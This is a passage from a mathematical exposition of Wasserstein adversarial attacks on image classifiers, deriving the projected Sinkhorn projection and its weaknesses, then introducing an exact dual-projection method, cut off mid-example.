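with the same constraints. The new objective is strictly convex in $\Pi$, so exactly one plan is optimal, and that plan has an explicit formula in terms of the multipliers.

To find the formula, divide the objective by $\gamma$ and attach a multiplier to each constraint: $\alpha_i$ to the sum of row $i$, $\beta_j$ to the sum of column $j$, and $\psi\ge0$ to the transport budget. The result is the Lagrangian

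$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_j(w_j-z_j)^2+\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}+\psi\Big(\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\varepsilon\Big)+\sum_i\alpha_i\Big(x_i-\sum_j\Pi_{ij}\Big)+\sum_j\beta_j\Big(z_j-\sum_i\Pi_{ij}\Big).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\Pi_{ij}$ to zero gives $\log\Pi_{ij}+1+\psi C_{ij}-\alpha_i-\beta_j=0$. The derivative with respect to $z_j$ gives $(z_j-w_j)/\gamma+\beta_j=0$. Therefore

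$$\Pi_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,K_{ij}\,e^{\beta_j},\qquad K_{ij}=e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1},\qquad z_j=w_j-\gamma\beta_j.$$

The plan again has the Sinkhorn form, but the ordinary iteration uses a fixed matrix $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\gamma}$. Here $\psi$ replaces $1/\gamma$, and the algorithm has to find it. A high $\psi$ shrinks the off-diagonal entries of $K$, so most of the mass stays where it is. In the units of the original objective, the multiplier on the transport budget is $\lambda=\gamma\psi$.

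The last formula gives the projected image without summing the columns of the plan. By the same formula, $\beta_j$ is the amount, in units of $\gamma$, by which the projection lowers pixel $j$ from its value in $w$.

Substituting both formulas into the Lagrangian leaves the dual function

$$g(\alpha,\beta,\psi)=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2-\psi\varepsilon+\sum_i\alpha_i x_i+\sum_j\beta_j w_j-\sum_{i,j}e^{\alpha_i}K_{ij}\,e^{\beta_j}.$$

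The dual problem is concave and has 1,569 variables for an MNIST digit. Projected Sinkhorn maximizes it by block coordinate ascent, improving one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed.

### Rescaling the rows

The derivative of $g$ with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $x_i$ minus the current sum of row $i$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\alpha_i=\log x_i-\log\sum_j K_{ij}\,e^{\beta_j}.$$

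This is the row step of the ordinary Sinkhorn iteration, written in logarithms, and it makes row $i$ sum to $x_i$.

This formula is correct in the paper's pseudocode and appendix, but the version in the main text omits $\log x_i$. Without that term, every row would sum to 1, and the plan's total mass would equal the number of pixels. Hu and colleagues also give the correct formula. Another equation in the paper omits the $-1$ from the exponent of $K$, which multiplies the whole table by $e$. This is harmless if the code omits it everywhere, because the row step divides the factor out.

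Most pixels of an MNIST digit are black, and they need some care because $\log x_i$ is minus infinity when $x_i=0$. The multiplier $e^{\alpha_i}$ is 0 for these pixels, since they have no mass to send, so code can compute it directly as $x_i$ divided by the sum. Cuturi deletes the rows for such pixels before starting.

### The Lambert W step

The column step has no known target to rescale to, since $z$ is what the projection is looking for. Let $s_j=\sum_i e^{\alpha_i}K_{ij}$ be the sum of column $j$ before its own multiplier applies. Setting the derivative of $g$ with respect to $\beta_j$ to zero gives

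$$w_j-\gamma\beta_j=s_j\,e^{\beta_j}.$$

The left side is $z_j$, the brightness that the image formula assigns to pixel $j$. The right side is the mass that the plan delivers there. The update chooses $\beta_j$ to make the two sides equal.

Each pixel has its own equation with one unknown, but $\beta_j$ appears both inside and outside an exponential, and no rearrangement with elementary functions isolates it. Write $t=z_j/\gamma$, so that $\beta_j=w_j/\gamma-t$. The equation becomes

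$$t\,e^{t}=\frac{s_j}{\gamma}\,e^{w_j/\gamma}.$$

The Lambert W function is the solution of equations of this type: $W(a)$ is the number $t$ for which $t\,e^t=a$. For example, $W(e)=1$, and $W(1)$ is about 0.567, because $0.567\times e^{0.567}$ is about 1. For a positive $a$ there is exactly one real solution, and it is positive. The update is therefore

$$\beta_j=\frac{w_j}{\gamma}-W\!\Big(\frac{s_j}{\gamma}\,e^{w_j/\gamma}\Big).$$

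Since $z_j=\gamma\,W(\cdot)$, no pixel of the projected image can be negative, even if the gradient step pushed $w_j$ below zero.

Taking logarithms shows what the step does to a pixel:

$$z_j+\gamma\log z_j=w_j+\gamma\log s_j.$$

The column target $z_j$ is a compromise between $w_j$, the value the attacker wants, and $s_j$, the value the current table would give. It is close to $w_j$ when $\gamma$ is tiny, because the logarithms then have little effect, and close to $s_j$ when $\gamma$ is huge and they dominate. The algorithm recomputes $z_j$ on every pass.

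Computers evaluate $W$ by successive approximation. Wong and colleagues' released code ports the routine from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, and Wu and colleagues say the computation uses Halley's method, a root-finding procedure. On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, they found that evaluating $W$ took about 26% of the time of each projected Sinkhorn iteration on MNIST, 28% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on ImageNet. Complexity estimates count this step as one operation per pixel, which understates the time it takes.

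The exponential $e^{w_j/\gamma}$ can also overflow. At $\gamma=1/3000$, a pixel holding 3% of the image's mass gives $e^{90}$, which exceeds the single-precision maximum. Solving the logarithmic equation directly would avoid this.

### Pricing the transport

No formula gives the best $\psi$ for fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the derivatives are simple. The slope of $g$ in $\psi$ is the transport cost of the current plan minus the budget, and the second derivative is $-\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2$. Newton's method, which approximates a function by a parabola and jumps to the parabola's peak, therefore gives

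$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+\frac{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\varepsilon}{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2}.$$

If the plan's transport cost exceeds the budget, $\psi$ increases, and on the next pass $K$ keeps more mass in place. If the cost is below the budget, $\psi$ decreases. Since $\psi$ must not be negative, the pseudocode of Hu and colleagues resets any negative value to zero. The algorithm takes only one Newton step before returning to the rows, because an exact $\psi$ would be out of date as soon as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed.

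With $u_i=e^{\alpha_i}$ and $v_j=e^{\beta_j}$, the whole loop starts from $v_j=1/n$ and $\psi=1$ and repeats these steps:

1. Compute $K_{ij}=e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}$.
2. Set $u_i=x_i/\sum_j K_{ij}v_j$.
3. Compute $s_j=\sum_i u_iK_{ij}$, find $\beta_j$ with the Lambert W function, and set $v_j=e^{\beta_j}$.
4. Compute the transport cost and take one Newton step in $\psi$.

When the variables stop changing, the loop returns $z=w-\gamma\beta$.

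For the two-pixel example with $\gamma=1$, a deliberately large value, the loop runs as follows.

| Iteration | $\psi$ | Image $z=w-\gamma\beta$ | Total mass | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | (0.877, 0.633) | 1.509 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 1.78 | (0.763, 0.401) | 1.165 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 2.29 | (0.733, 0.315) | 1.048 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 2.49 | (0.726, 0.287) | 1.013 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 2.51 | (0.723, 0.281) | 1.004 | 0.100 |
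| Limit | 2.51 | (0.720, 0.280) | 1.000 | 0.100 |

The first plan has a transport cost of 0.451, more than four times the budget, so the Newton step raises $\psi$ from 1 to 1.78. The total mass starts at 1.509 because the column step changes the row sums that the previous step set. The excess transport cost and the error in total mass shrink together over the iterations.

The limit approximates the exact answer of $(0.7,0.3)$, and a smaller $\gamma$ brings it closer. With $\gamma=0.3$ the loop converges to $(0.704,0.296)$, and with $\gamma=0.1$ it matches the exact answer to four decimal places. Real images need far smaller values of $\gamma$. Wong and colleagues used 1/1000 on MNIST and 1/3000 on CIFAR-10.

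### Inside the ball but not the nearest point

The entropy term changes the objective but not the constraints. Once the loop has converged, the rows of $\Pi$ sum to $x$, its columns sum to $z$, and its transport cost is at most $\varepsilon$. Such a plan proves that $z$ lies in the ball, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The projection error caused by the entropy term can therefore weaken the attack, but it cannot put $z$ outside the ball.

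The image is not the closest one because the formula for $\Pi$ contains only exponentials, which are never zero. Every pixel that has mass therefore sends some of it to every pixel within reach, including in directions that don't help the attacker. In the example, the final plan moves 0.09 to the right and 0.01 back to the left. This uses 0.10 of transport, although 0.08 would have produced the same image, so a fifth of the allowed transport is wasted. On real images the waste is much larger and seriously weakens the attack.

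Wu and colleagues independently checked feasibility by attacking the first 100 MNIST test images with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and computing the exact Wasserstein distance of each result with a linear-programming solver. Every image from projected Sinkhorn was within the limit. The check covers only the transport budget, and the method can still produce pixel values above 1.

The guarantee holds at convergence, but implementations stop a little earlier. Wong and colleagues stop once the dual function changes by less than about one part in ten thousand, which measures progress but not whether the constraints hold. Hu and colleagues check the constraints directly. For attacks, they continue until the plan exceeds the budget by no more than 1% and the total mass is within 0.01 of 1. The two-pixel run fails this test after four iterations, when it is 2.8% over budget, and passes after five. For adversarial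 training, they loosen both thresholds to 0.1 because training images don't have to satisfy the threat model strictly.

The released package also caps the number of iterations, at 50 by default. Wu and colleagues counted 80 to 92 iterations per projection on MNIST with the original $\gamma$. With the default cap, the projection may therefore stop there before it converges and return an image that is not guaranteed to lie in the ball.

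### Local transport and running time

Each iteration multiplies $n\times n$ matrices by vectors of length $n$. Wong and colleagues count eight $O(n^2)$ operations per iteration, so doubling the width and height of a picture quadruples $n$ and multiplies the work by 16. Memory is also a limit. An ImageNet photograph of $224\times224$ pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and a full transport plan for it would have about 22.7 billion entries, which take up 91 gigabytes in single precision.

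Local transport removes most of this by letting mass move only within a $k\times k$ window centred on its starting pixel, usually $5\times5$. Each row of the plan then has at most $k^2$ nonzero entries, and each iteration takes $O(nk^2)$ operations. With a $5\times5$ window, a CIFAR-10 photograph needs 76,800 entries, compared with more than 3 million for the three full channel plans together. The ImageNet photograph needs 3.8 million.

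The saving is easy to implement because the transport cost depends only on the offset between two pixels, so one $5\times5$ table of costs serves the whole image. The package by Wong and colleagues builds this table from the window size and the exponent $p$. Multiplying by $K$ then means sliding a small window over the image and taking weighted sums, which graphics processors do quickly.

A transport plan confined to the window is still an ordinary transport plan, so every image the restricted attack finds also lies in the unrestricted ball. The restriction rules out long moves, and Hu and colleagues note that a $5\times5$ window cannot reproduce a shift of more than two pixels. Mass can travel no further than a corner of the window, a distance of 2.83, so with $p=1$ raising the budget above 2.83 per unit of mass has no further effect.

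With this window, Wong and colleagues' projection took 30 to 40 iterations on CIFAR-10, at about 0.02 seconds per iteration for a batch of 100 images on a Titan X graphics card. Projecting a batch once therefore takes 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, which is fast enough for testing a classifier but slow for training one. If training used 40 PGD steps, as Maini and colleagues did for their ℓ∞ attack, the projections alone would take 3.3 to 4.4 hours for each pass through the 50,000 training images.

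Successive PGD steps pose similar projection problems, so Hu and colleagues start each projection from the previous one's final multipliers. In their version of the algorithm, which also limits pixel values, this cut the time for attacking the MNIST test set from 78 minutes to 38. When they raised the length of the gradient step from 0.02 to 0.08 of the image's mass, an MNIST attack took 3.0 hours instead of 1.8, because the iteration needs longer to converge after a larger step.

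*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) avoids this projection. Its attack represents a change to the image as flows of mass between pixels and runs PGD on those flows, where projection takes much less computation. In first experiments, with each attack limited to 30 iterations, it was around 160 times faster per image than the attack of Wong and colleagues. It was also somewhat weaker, since its adversarial examples were about 1.2 times as far from the originals.

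### Choosing the window, γ and p

Wong and colleagues tested the effect of the window size, the regularisation constant and the exponent $p$. A $3\times3$ window was too small, since the attack left the robust MNIST classifier with 41% accuracy. With that window, mass can move at most one pixel horizontally and vertically, a distance of 1.41 at the corners, whatever the budget. High accuracy under a local attack may therefore be due to a small window rather than the classifier's robustness.

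As in the ordinary Sinkhorn iteration, a smaller $\gamma$ makes the projection more accurate but slower. Wu and colleagues reran the attack with several values of $\gamma$ and recorded how many iterations each projection needed.

| Dataset | $\gamma$ | Iterations per projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1/1000 | 80 to 92 |
| MNIST | 1/1500 | 110 to 116, with numerical failures at radii of 0.4 and above |
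| MNIST | 1/2000 | numerical failure |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/3000 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/10,000 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/20,000 | numerical failure |
| ImageNet | 1/100,000 | 42 to 43 |
| ImageNet | 1/200,000 | 71 to 72 |
| ImageNet | 1/1,000,000 | numerical failure |

The count of 33 iterations on CIFAR-10 agrees with the 30 to 40 in the original timings. The range of usable values differs so much between datasets that a setting tuned on one is of little use on another. Nobody has established how fast the iteration converges in general, and Wu and colleagues enter a question mark for its convergence rate in their comparison of algorithms.

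The exponent $p$ enters only through the cost matrix, so changing it doesn't alter the update formulas. Different pixels are at least one pixel apart, so squaring the distance never lowers the cost of moving mass between them. At the same limit on total cost, every image allowed for $p=2$ is therefore also allowed for $p=1$, and an adversarial example found with $p=2$ is also valid for $p=1$.

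## Why the Sinkhorn projection gives weak attacks

Projected Sinkhorn returns images inside the Wasserstein ball, but usually much closer to the original than the budget allows. This greatly weakens the attack, because the harm an attacker can do depends on how far PGD can move through the ball. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that their approximation may not find the point nearest to the target, but considered this a minor drawback. In 2020, one group attributed the weakness to the entropy term in the projection, and another to the gradient step before it.

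### An image that should not move

Take the two-pixel image $x=(0.8,0.2)$ with a budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$, and project $x$ onto its own ball. Since $x$ is the centre of the ball, the exact projection leaves it where it is. Now let $\gamma$ be so large that the entropy term outweighs the squared distance. The algorithm then finds the most spread-out plan that fits the budget, which is

$$\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{-\psi C_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{-\psi C_{ik}}}.$$

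This plan moves the same share of mass out of each pixel, and the multiplier $\psi$ rises until that share is 10%. So 0.08 moves from left to right, 0.02 moves from right to left, and the image becomes $(0.74,0.26)$. The plan uses the whole budget of 0.1, but the true distance between the two images is only 0.06, because 0.02 of the movement in each direction cancels out.

The formula blurs the image, because each pixel becomes a weighted mixture of itself and its neighbours. The effect is well known outside adversarial attacks. *Examining Entropic Unbalanced Optimal Transport and Sinkhorn Divergences for Spatial Forecast Verification* (2024), which uses optimal transport to score weather forecasts, calls it blurring and notes that the regularised distance from a picture to itself is not zero. The usual correction to the regularised distance between two pictures subtracts half of each picture's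 regularised distance to itself. This does not directly help an attacker, who needs a nearby image rather than a corrected distance.

With two pixels, a small $\gamma$ solves the problem. At $\gamma=1/1000$ the projection of $x$ is $(0.7996,0.2004)$, which is close enough for practical purposes. Real images are harder because the squared distance shrinks as the mass spreads over more pixels, while the entropy term does not.

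In a digit with 100 white pixels, each holding 0.01 of the mass, sending a tenth of every pixel's mass to a neighbour lowers $\sum\Pi\log\Pi$ by 0.325, which reduces the entropy term of the objective by 0.000325 at $\gamma=1/1000$. Erasing one white pixel adds only $\tfrac12\times0.01^2=0.00005$ to the squared-distance term, so the gain from spreading mass outweighs the error from erasing six white pixels. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with equal values, at $\gamma=1/3000$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, the same calculation shows that the gain outweighs the error from erasing about 200 of the 3,072 values. Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering a uniform image, and their experiments also needed a smaller $\gamma$ for larger images.

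### How much of the budget goes unused

Wu and colleagues measured the error on two random $20\times20$-pixel images, each with total mass 1, whose true distance was 0.797. They projected the second image onto balls around the first and used a linear-programming solver to compute the exact distance from the first image to each result. For a ball of radius 0.5, the correct projection lies on the boundary, at distance 0.5. A ball of radius 1 already contains the second image, so the projection should return it unchanged, at distance 0.797.

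| $\gamma$ | Distance at $\varepsilon=0.5$ | Iterations | Distance at $\varepsilon=1$ | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| 1/5000 | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| 1/20,000 | numerical failure | – | numerical failure | – |
| Exact answer | 0.500 | – | 0.797 | – |

The distances fall short of the correct values at every $\gamma$ for which the algorithm ran. The result is worse for the larger ball, even though the correct projection there leaves the input unchanged. The test used a single pair of noise images, so the exact percentages mean little for photographs, but both algorithms that Wu and colleagues propose matched the correct distances to three decimals on the same problem.

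Their feasibility check on real attacks is more direct. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.5$, PGD with projected Sinkhorn produced images at an average distance of 0.110 from the originals, or 22% of the budget, while PGD with exact projection reached 0.493. Some of that difference came from pixel values above 1, but after correcting for this the exact attack still reached 0.445, about four times the distance of projected Sinkhorn. Hu and colleagues independently observed that the original attack often uses less than half of its budget.

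### Why a smaller γ is not enough

Lowering $\gamma$ makes the attack stronger, but not enough to match exact projection. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with $\varepsilon=0.005$, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell from 85.7% at $\gamma=1/3000$ to 65.6% at $\gamma=1/10{,}000$. Exact projection brought it down to 3.4%, and the Sinkhorn attack failed numerically at $\gamma=1/20{,}000$.

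The failure comes from overflow of $e^{w_j/\gamma}$ in the column step. Ordinary Sinkhorn has a similar problem, and Peyré and Cuturi say that working with logarithms alleviates it to some extent. *Stabilized Sparse Scaling Algorithms for Entropy Regularized Transport Problems* (2016) combines the use of logarithms with several other changes, including truncating the matrix $K$. So overflow is partly an implementation problem, and a more careful version of projected Sinkhorn could probably run at a smaller $\gamma$ than the released one.

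A smaller $\gamma$ would still need more iterations. In the test on random images, a tenfold reduction in $\gamma$ raised the number of iterations from 28 to 205 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, and the result was still 13% short of the boundary. An attack has to run these iterations at every PGD step. The 2016 paper also discusses gradually reducing the regularisation during the run, a standard way to speed up the ordinary iteration, and notes that one version with a convergence proof needs exponentially more iterations as the target value shrinks.

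### Small steps stall and large steps are noisy

PGD projects after every step, so even a small error in the projection can accumulate. The projected image is $z=w-\gamma\beta$, where $w$ is the image after the gradient step. With a sign step of length $\eta$, measured as a share of the image's mass, $w=z+\eta s$, where $s_j$ is $+1$ for a pixel that the attacker wants to brighten and $-1$ for one to darken. If the signs stay the same, PGD settles at the point where the projection undoes each step exactly:

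$$z=z+\eta s-\gamma\beta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta_j=\frac{\eta}{\gamma}\,s_j.$$

The plan multiplies the mass arriving at pixel $j$ by $e^{\beta_j}$. A pixel the attacker wants to brighten therefore gets $e^{2\eta/\gamma}$ times the weight of an equally distant pixel the attacker wants to darken. If $\eta$ is much smaller than $\gamma$, this factor is close to 1 and the plan is nearly the plain blur, whatever the gradient is.

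The Sinkhorn projection can weaken an attack badly, as the two-pixel image shows. If the attacker wants to brighten the left pixel of $(0.8,0.2)$, the best image in the ball is $(0.9,0.1)$.

| Step length $\eta$ | Where PGD settles |
|---|---|
| $0.01\,\gamma$ | (0.741, 0.259) |
| $0.1\,\gamma$ | (0.753, 0.247) |
| $\gamma$ | (0.877, 0.123) |
| $10\,\gamma$ | (0.900, 0.100) |

With the two shortest steps, the left pixel ends up darker than it started, although every gradient step brightened it. PGD makes progress only if the step is longer than about $0.4\,\gamma$. The final image depends only on the ratio of the step length to $\gamma$, so lengthening the step has the same effect as lowering $\gamma$.

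Wong and colleagues used a step of 0.1 in pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image with a total mass of 1,536, that is 0.000065 of the mass, about a fifth of their $\gamma$ of 1/3000. The converged transport plan therefore weights a pixel to be brightened only 1.5 times as heavily as one to be darkened.

Wu and colleagues' experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PGD with projected Sinkhorn barely reduced accuracy with a step size of 0.01 or 0.001. They argue that each inaccurate projection pulls the image back towards the centre of the ball, so the attack never gets away from it. Step sizes of 0.1 and 1.0 did make progress, but the loss fluctuated between iterations and stayed lower than with their own attacks. With exact projection, the best step size was 0.01.

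A long step is noisy because it lands far outside the ball. The latest gradient then largely determines where the projection puts the image, so a small change in the gradient can move the projected image to a different part of the boundary. Long steps also increase $w_j$ and with it the exponent $w_j/\gamma$, so they lead to the same overflow as a small $\gamma$. On the first batch of images, Wu and colleagues got the lowest accuracy with a step of 1.0, but they had to use 0.1 because the longer step kept causing overflow on later batches.

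### The sign step was also at fault

Hu and colleagues kept the entropic projection but changed the gradient step. The original attack's sign step discards the size of the gradient, which matters a lot when the budget is small.

Suppose moving mass between one pair of neighbouring pixels raises the loss by 0.02 per unit, and between another pair by 0.0002 per unit. The sign step changes both pairs equally, so an exact projection splits the budget evenly and uses half of it on a pair that barely affects the loss. The ℓ2 step is proportional to the gradient, so it changes the first pair 100 times as much as the second. If the step is long enough, the projection then uses the whole budget on the first pair.

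Hu and colleagues first lengthened the sign step to 0.06 of the image's total mass, which is 60 times the original step for a digit with a mass of 100. They then replaced the sign step with an ℓ2 step, scaled to have the same largest pixel change. They tested each version on the classifiers that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. Radii are given as $\varepsilon$ times the number of pixels, so 100 on MNIST is a radius of 0.128.

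| Classifier | Attack | Accuracy at 100 | Accuracy at 200 | Accuracy at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 94% | 91% | 83% |
| MNIST | Longer sign step | 88% | 69% | 12% |
| MNIST | Longer ℓ2 step | 39% | 8% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Longer sign step | 55% | 23% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Longer ℓ2 step | 20% | 9% | 1% |

At radius 100 on MNIST, nearly all of the improvement came from changing the direction of the step. At radius 500, the longer sign step alone was enough to break both classifiers, presumably because a large budget leaves room for some waste. Hu and colleagues lengthened the step before changing its direction and don't report an ℓ2 step at the original length, so the table can't show how much the better direction would have achieved without the longer step. The arithmetic in the previous section suggests it would have achieved little.

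Once the step is long enough, lengthening it further does little to strengthen the attack. On their own adversarially trained MNIST classifier, accuracy at radius 100 was 84% with a step of 0.02 of the mass and 81% with steps of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Beyond 0.08 the iteration ran into numerical problems. For radii below about 0.06 they found a shorter step better, because a step much longer than the radius only slows convergence. They set the step to half the radius whenever that was less than 0.06.

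These classifiers were trained against the original attack, so they might be unusually good at resisting it. A standard MNIST classifier gives a cleaner comparison. The original attack needed an average radius of 0.443 to make this classifier misclassify an image. Keeping pixel values in range raised the average slightly, to 0.460. With the new step, the average fell to 0.135.

This can be checked against the exact attack, because the average breaking radius equals the area under the curve of accuracy against radius. After the pixel-range correction, Wu and colleagues' accuracies for exact projection on their standard MNIST classifier imply an average breaking radius of about 0.13. This estimate is rough because it interpolates between radii 0.1 apart, but it suggests that on MNIST a long ℓ2 step makes up for most of the projection error. The entropic projection is therefore less harmful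 than the first measurements suggest, provided the step is long and points in a good direction.

Later work has not always adopted either repair. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), which tries to recover the original image from an attacked one, follows the settings of Wong and colleagues, with a radius of 0.1, up to 400 iterations and a step based on ℓ∞. It found Wasserstein attacks harder to undo than the ℓp attacks it trained on, but this result applies to the weak version of the Wasserstein attack. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* also used the original attack as the benchmark for its flow-based attack, although the original needed about three times the necessary distance on MNIST.

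### Do Wasserstein perturbations trace shapes?

Wong and colleagues reported that the structure of their perturbations reflected the content of the image. On an MNIST digit, the changes followed the strokes, while an ℓ∞ attack also altered the black background. They saw similar outlines in CIFAR-10 photographs and presented this structure as a property of the Wasserstein metric.

Wu and colleagues argued that the outlines came instead from the entropy term, which blurs the image. A blur changes an image only at its edges. For example, if each pixel in the row $(0.2,0.2,0.2,0.8,0.8,0.8)$ sends 5% of its mass to each neighbour, pixels in the flat parts receive as much as they send and don't change. At the edge, the bright pixel sends 0.04 to the dark one and gets back 0.01, so the row becomes $(0.2,0.2,0.23,0.77,0.8,0.8)$. The resulting perturbation outlines the object but does not depend on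 the classifier's gradient.

They tested this by varying the entropy term. PGD with exact projection, which has no entropy term, produced perturbations that moved mass at only a few pixels and showed no outlines. Their Frank–Wolfe attack, which has its own small entropy term, did the same when the term's constant was 0.001. As they gradually raised the constant, the outlines reappeared, and at 10 the perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 clearly followed the shapes in the images. Projected Sinkhorn also drew outlines when run for 1,000 iterations with a short step of 0.01. With a step of 0.1 it often produced blurry changes that followed the shapes less clearly, as one would expect if a longer step weakens the influence of the entropy term.

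The evidence consists of example pictures, and Wu and colleagues do not measure how closely a perturbation follows an outline. But changing the entropy constant alone made the effect appear and disappear, which strongly suggests that the constant causes it. The original observation still holds in part for MNIST. The black background of a digit has no mass to move, and a $5\times5$ window lets mass move at most two pixels in each direction, so any Wasserstein perturbation must stay on or near the digit's strokes. A photograph has brightness almost everywhere, so the exact attack can change a few pixels unrelated to the object's outline.

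## Exact projection by a one-variable dual search

Wong and colleagues had considered exact projection too computationally demanding, but in 2020 Wu and colleagues made it practical by searching over transport plans instead of images. In this form, only the transport budget links the rows of the plan, and a one-variable search can handle that constraint.

### From images to transport plans

The attacker wants the image $z$ with the highest loss among those with $W(x,z)\le\delta$, where $\delta=\varepsilon\|x\|_1$ is the budget in units of brightness. Checking whether a given $z$ meets this limit means solving a linear program, but checking a transport plan only takes a few sums, so the new problem uses the plan as its unknown:

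$$\max_{\Pi\ge0}\ \ell(\Pi^\top\mathbf 1,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1=x,\qquad \langle\Pi,C\rangle\le\delta.$$

Here $\Pi\mathbf 1$ lists the row sums, $\langle\Pi,C\rangle=\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}$ is the transport cost, and $\Pi^\top\mathbf 1$ lists the column sums, which form the attacked image $x_{adv}$. The column constraints disappear because the image is now simply whatever the columns add up to. Every image in the ball has a plan that meets these constraints, and every such plan produces an image in the ball, so the maximum loss is the same as before. (The formulation leaves out the upper limit of 1 on pixel values, which needs a separate step.)

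The gradient passes through the column sums easily. Adding a little mass to $\Pi_{ij}$ brightens pixel $j$ by that amount, wherever the mass came from, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \Pi_{ij}}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}.$$

Every row of this table is a copy of the ordinary image gradient, and the attacker needs only one backward pass through the network per step. The attack moves the plan to $G=\Pi+\eta\nabla_\Pi\ell$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient has been divided by its largest absolute entry. It then looks for the nearest plan that obeys the constraints:

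$$\min_{\Pi\ge0}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(\Pi_{ij}-G_{ij})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1=x,\quad \langle\Pi,C\rangle\le\delta.$$

Each row constraint involves only one row. Without the budget, the problem would split into $n$ small problems, one for each pixel that sends mass.

### Dykstra's alternating projections

The first attempt of Wu and colleagues treated the constraints as two separate convex sets. One set contains the non-negative plans with the correct row sums, and the other contains the tables whose transport cost is at most $\delta$. Projecting onto either set alone is easy. For the budget, the formula is

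$$\Pi-\frac{\max\{\langle\Pi,C\rangle-\delta,\,0\}}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2}\,C,$$

which lowers each entry in proportion to its distance until the cost is back at $\delta$.

Projecting onto the two sets in turn leads to a plan that satisfies both, but usually not to the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm, from the 1980s, converges to the nearest plan by storing the change made by the last projection onto each set and undoing it before projecting onto that set again.

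It converges slowly, though. On a random $100\times100$ plan for a $10\times10$ image, Wu found that the constraint violations took a few hundred iterations to start shrinking at a steady rate, and that this rate was not fast. Each iteration projects all the rows, and PGD would have to run the whole procedure at each step.

### One multiplier for the whole plan

Dual projection instead puts a price $\lambda\ge0$ on transport and keeps the row constraints as they are. The dual function is

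$$g(\lambda)=\min_{\Pi\ge0,\ \Pi\mathbf 1=x}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}(\Pi_{ij}-G_{ij})^2+\lambda\big(\langle\Pi,C\rangle-\delta\big).$$

Completing the square turns the part that depends on $\Pi$ into $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\big(\Pi_{ij}-(G_{ij}-\lambda C_{ij})\big)^2$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best plan is therefore the projection of $G-\lambda C$ onto the plans with the correct row sums, which can be computed separately for each row. Subtracting $\lambda C$ lowers the entries for distant pixels most.

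The set of non-negative lists with a given sum is a simplex, and projecting onto it is a standard routine. Every entry that stays positive must shift by the same amount $\tau$, since otherwise moving a little mass from one entry to another would bring the list closer to its target. The routine works as follows for a list $v$ and a required sum $s$:

1. Sort the entries from largest to smallest, $u_1\ge u_2\ge\dots$
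2. For each $j$, compute $\tau_j=(u_1+\dots+u_j-s)/j$, and find the last $j$ for which $u_j>\tau_j$.
3. Subtract that $\tau_j$ from every entry of $v$, and set any negative result to zero.

For $v=(0.6,0.5,0.1)$ and $s=0.7$, the candidate shifts are $-0.1$, $0.2$ and $0.167$. The third entry, 0.1, is below 0.167, so the shift is 0.2 and the result is $(0.4,0.3,0)$. The shift can also be negative, which raises the entries. Other algorithms still commonly use this routine. For example, *Accelerated Algorithm for Sparse Regularized Partial Optimal Transport* (2026) flattens a whole plan into one list and uses the routine to fix its total mass.

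The derivative of the dual function is

$$g'(\lambda)=\langle\tilde\Pi,C\rangle-\delta,$$

where $\tilde\Pi$ is the best plan at that price. It is simply the transport cost minus the budget. The best plan also changes with $\lambda$, but at a minimum small changes in the plan have no first-order effect on the value, so they do not appear in the derivative (this is Danskin's theorem).

As in the earlier Lagrange example, the sign of the slope shows whether $\lambda$ is too low or too high. If the plan is within budget at $\lambda=0$, the budget doesn't bind and the optimal $\lambda$ is 0.

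A search also needs an upper end. Wu and colleagues proved that the best price satisfies

$$0\le\lambda^\star\le\frac{2\max_{i,j}|G_{ij}|+\max_i x_i}{\min_{i\ne j}C_{ij}}.$$

The proof uses a property of the simplex routine. If one entry exceeds every other by at least the required sum, it receives all the mass, because if another entry kept a positive share $a$, moving $a$ to the largest entry would bring the list closer to its target. When the dual variable is above the bound, the transport penalty is large enough that the diagonal entry exceeds the others by this margin in every row. All mass then stays in place, so the transport cost is zero and the slope is $-\delta$, which means that no such value of the dual variable can be optimal.

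Bisection then finds the dual variable between 0 and this bound. Each step tests the midpoint of the interval and keeps the half where the slope changes sign. Ten steps shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024, which adds about three decimal digits of precision.

### A two-pixel example

Let $x=(1,0)$, with a cost of 1 for moving a unit of mass between the pixels and a budget of $\delta=0.25$. The attack starts from the plan that leaves everything in place. Suppose the normalised gradient is $(-0.6,1.0)$ and the step size is 1. Then

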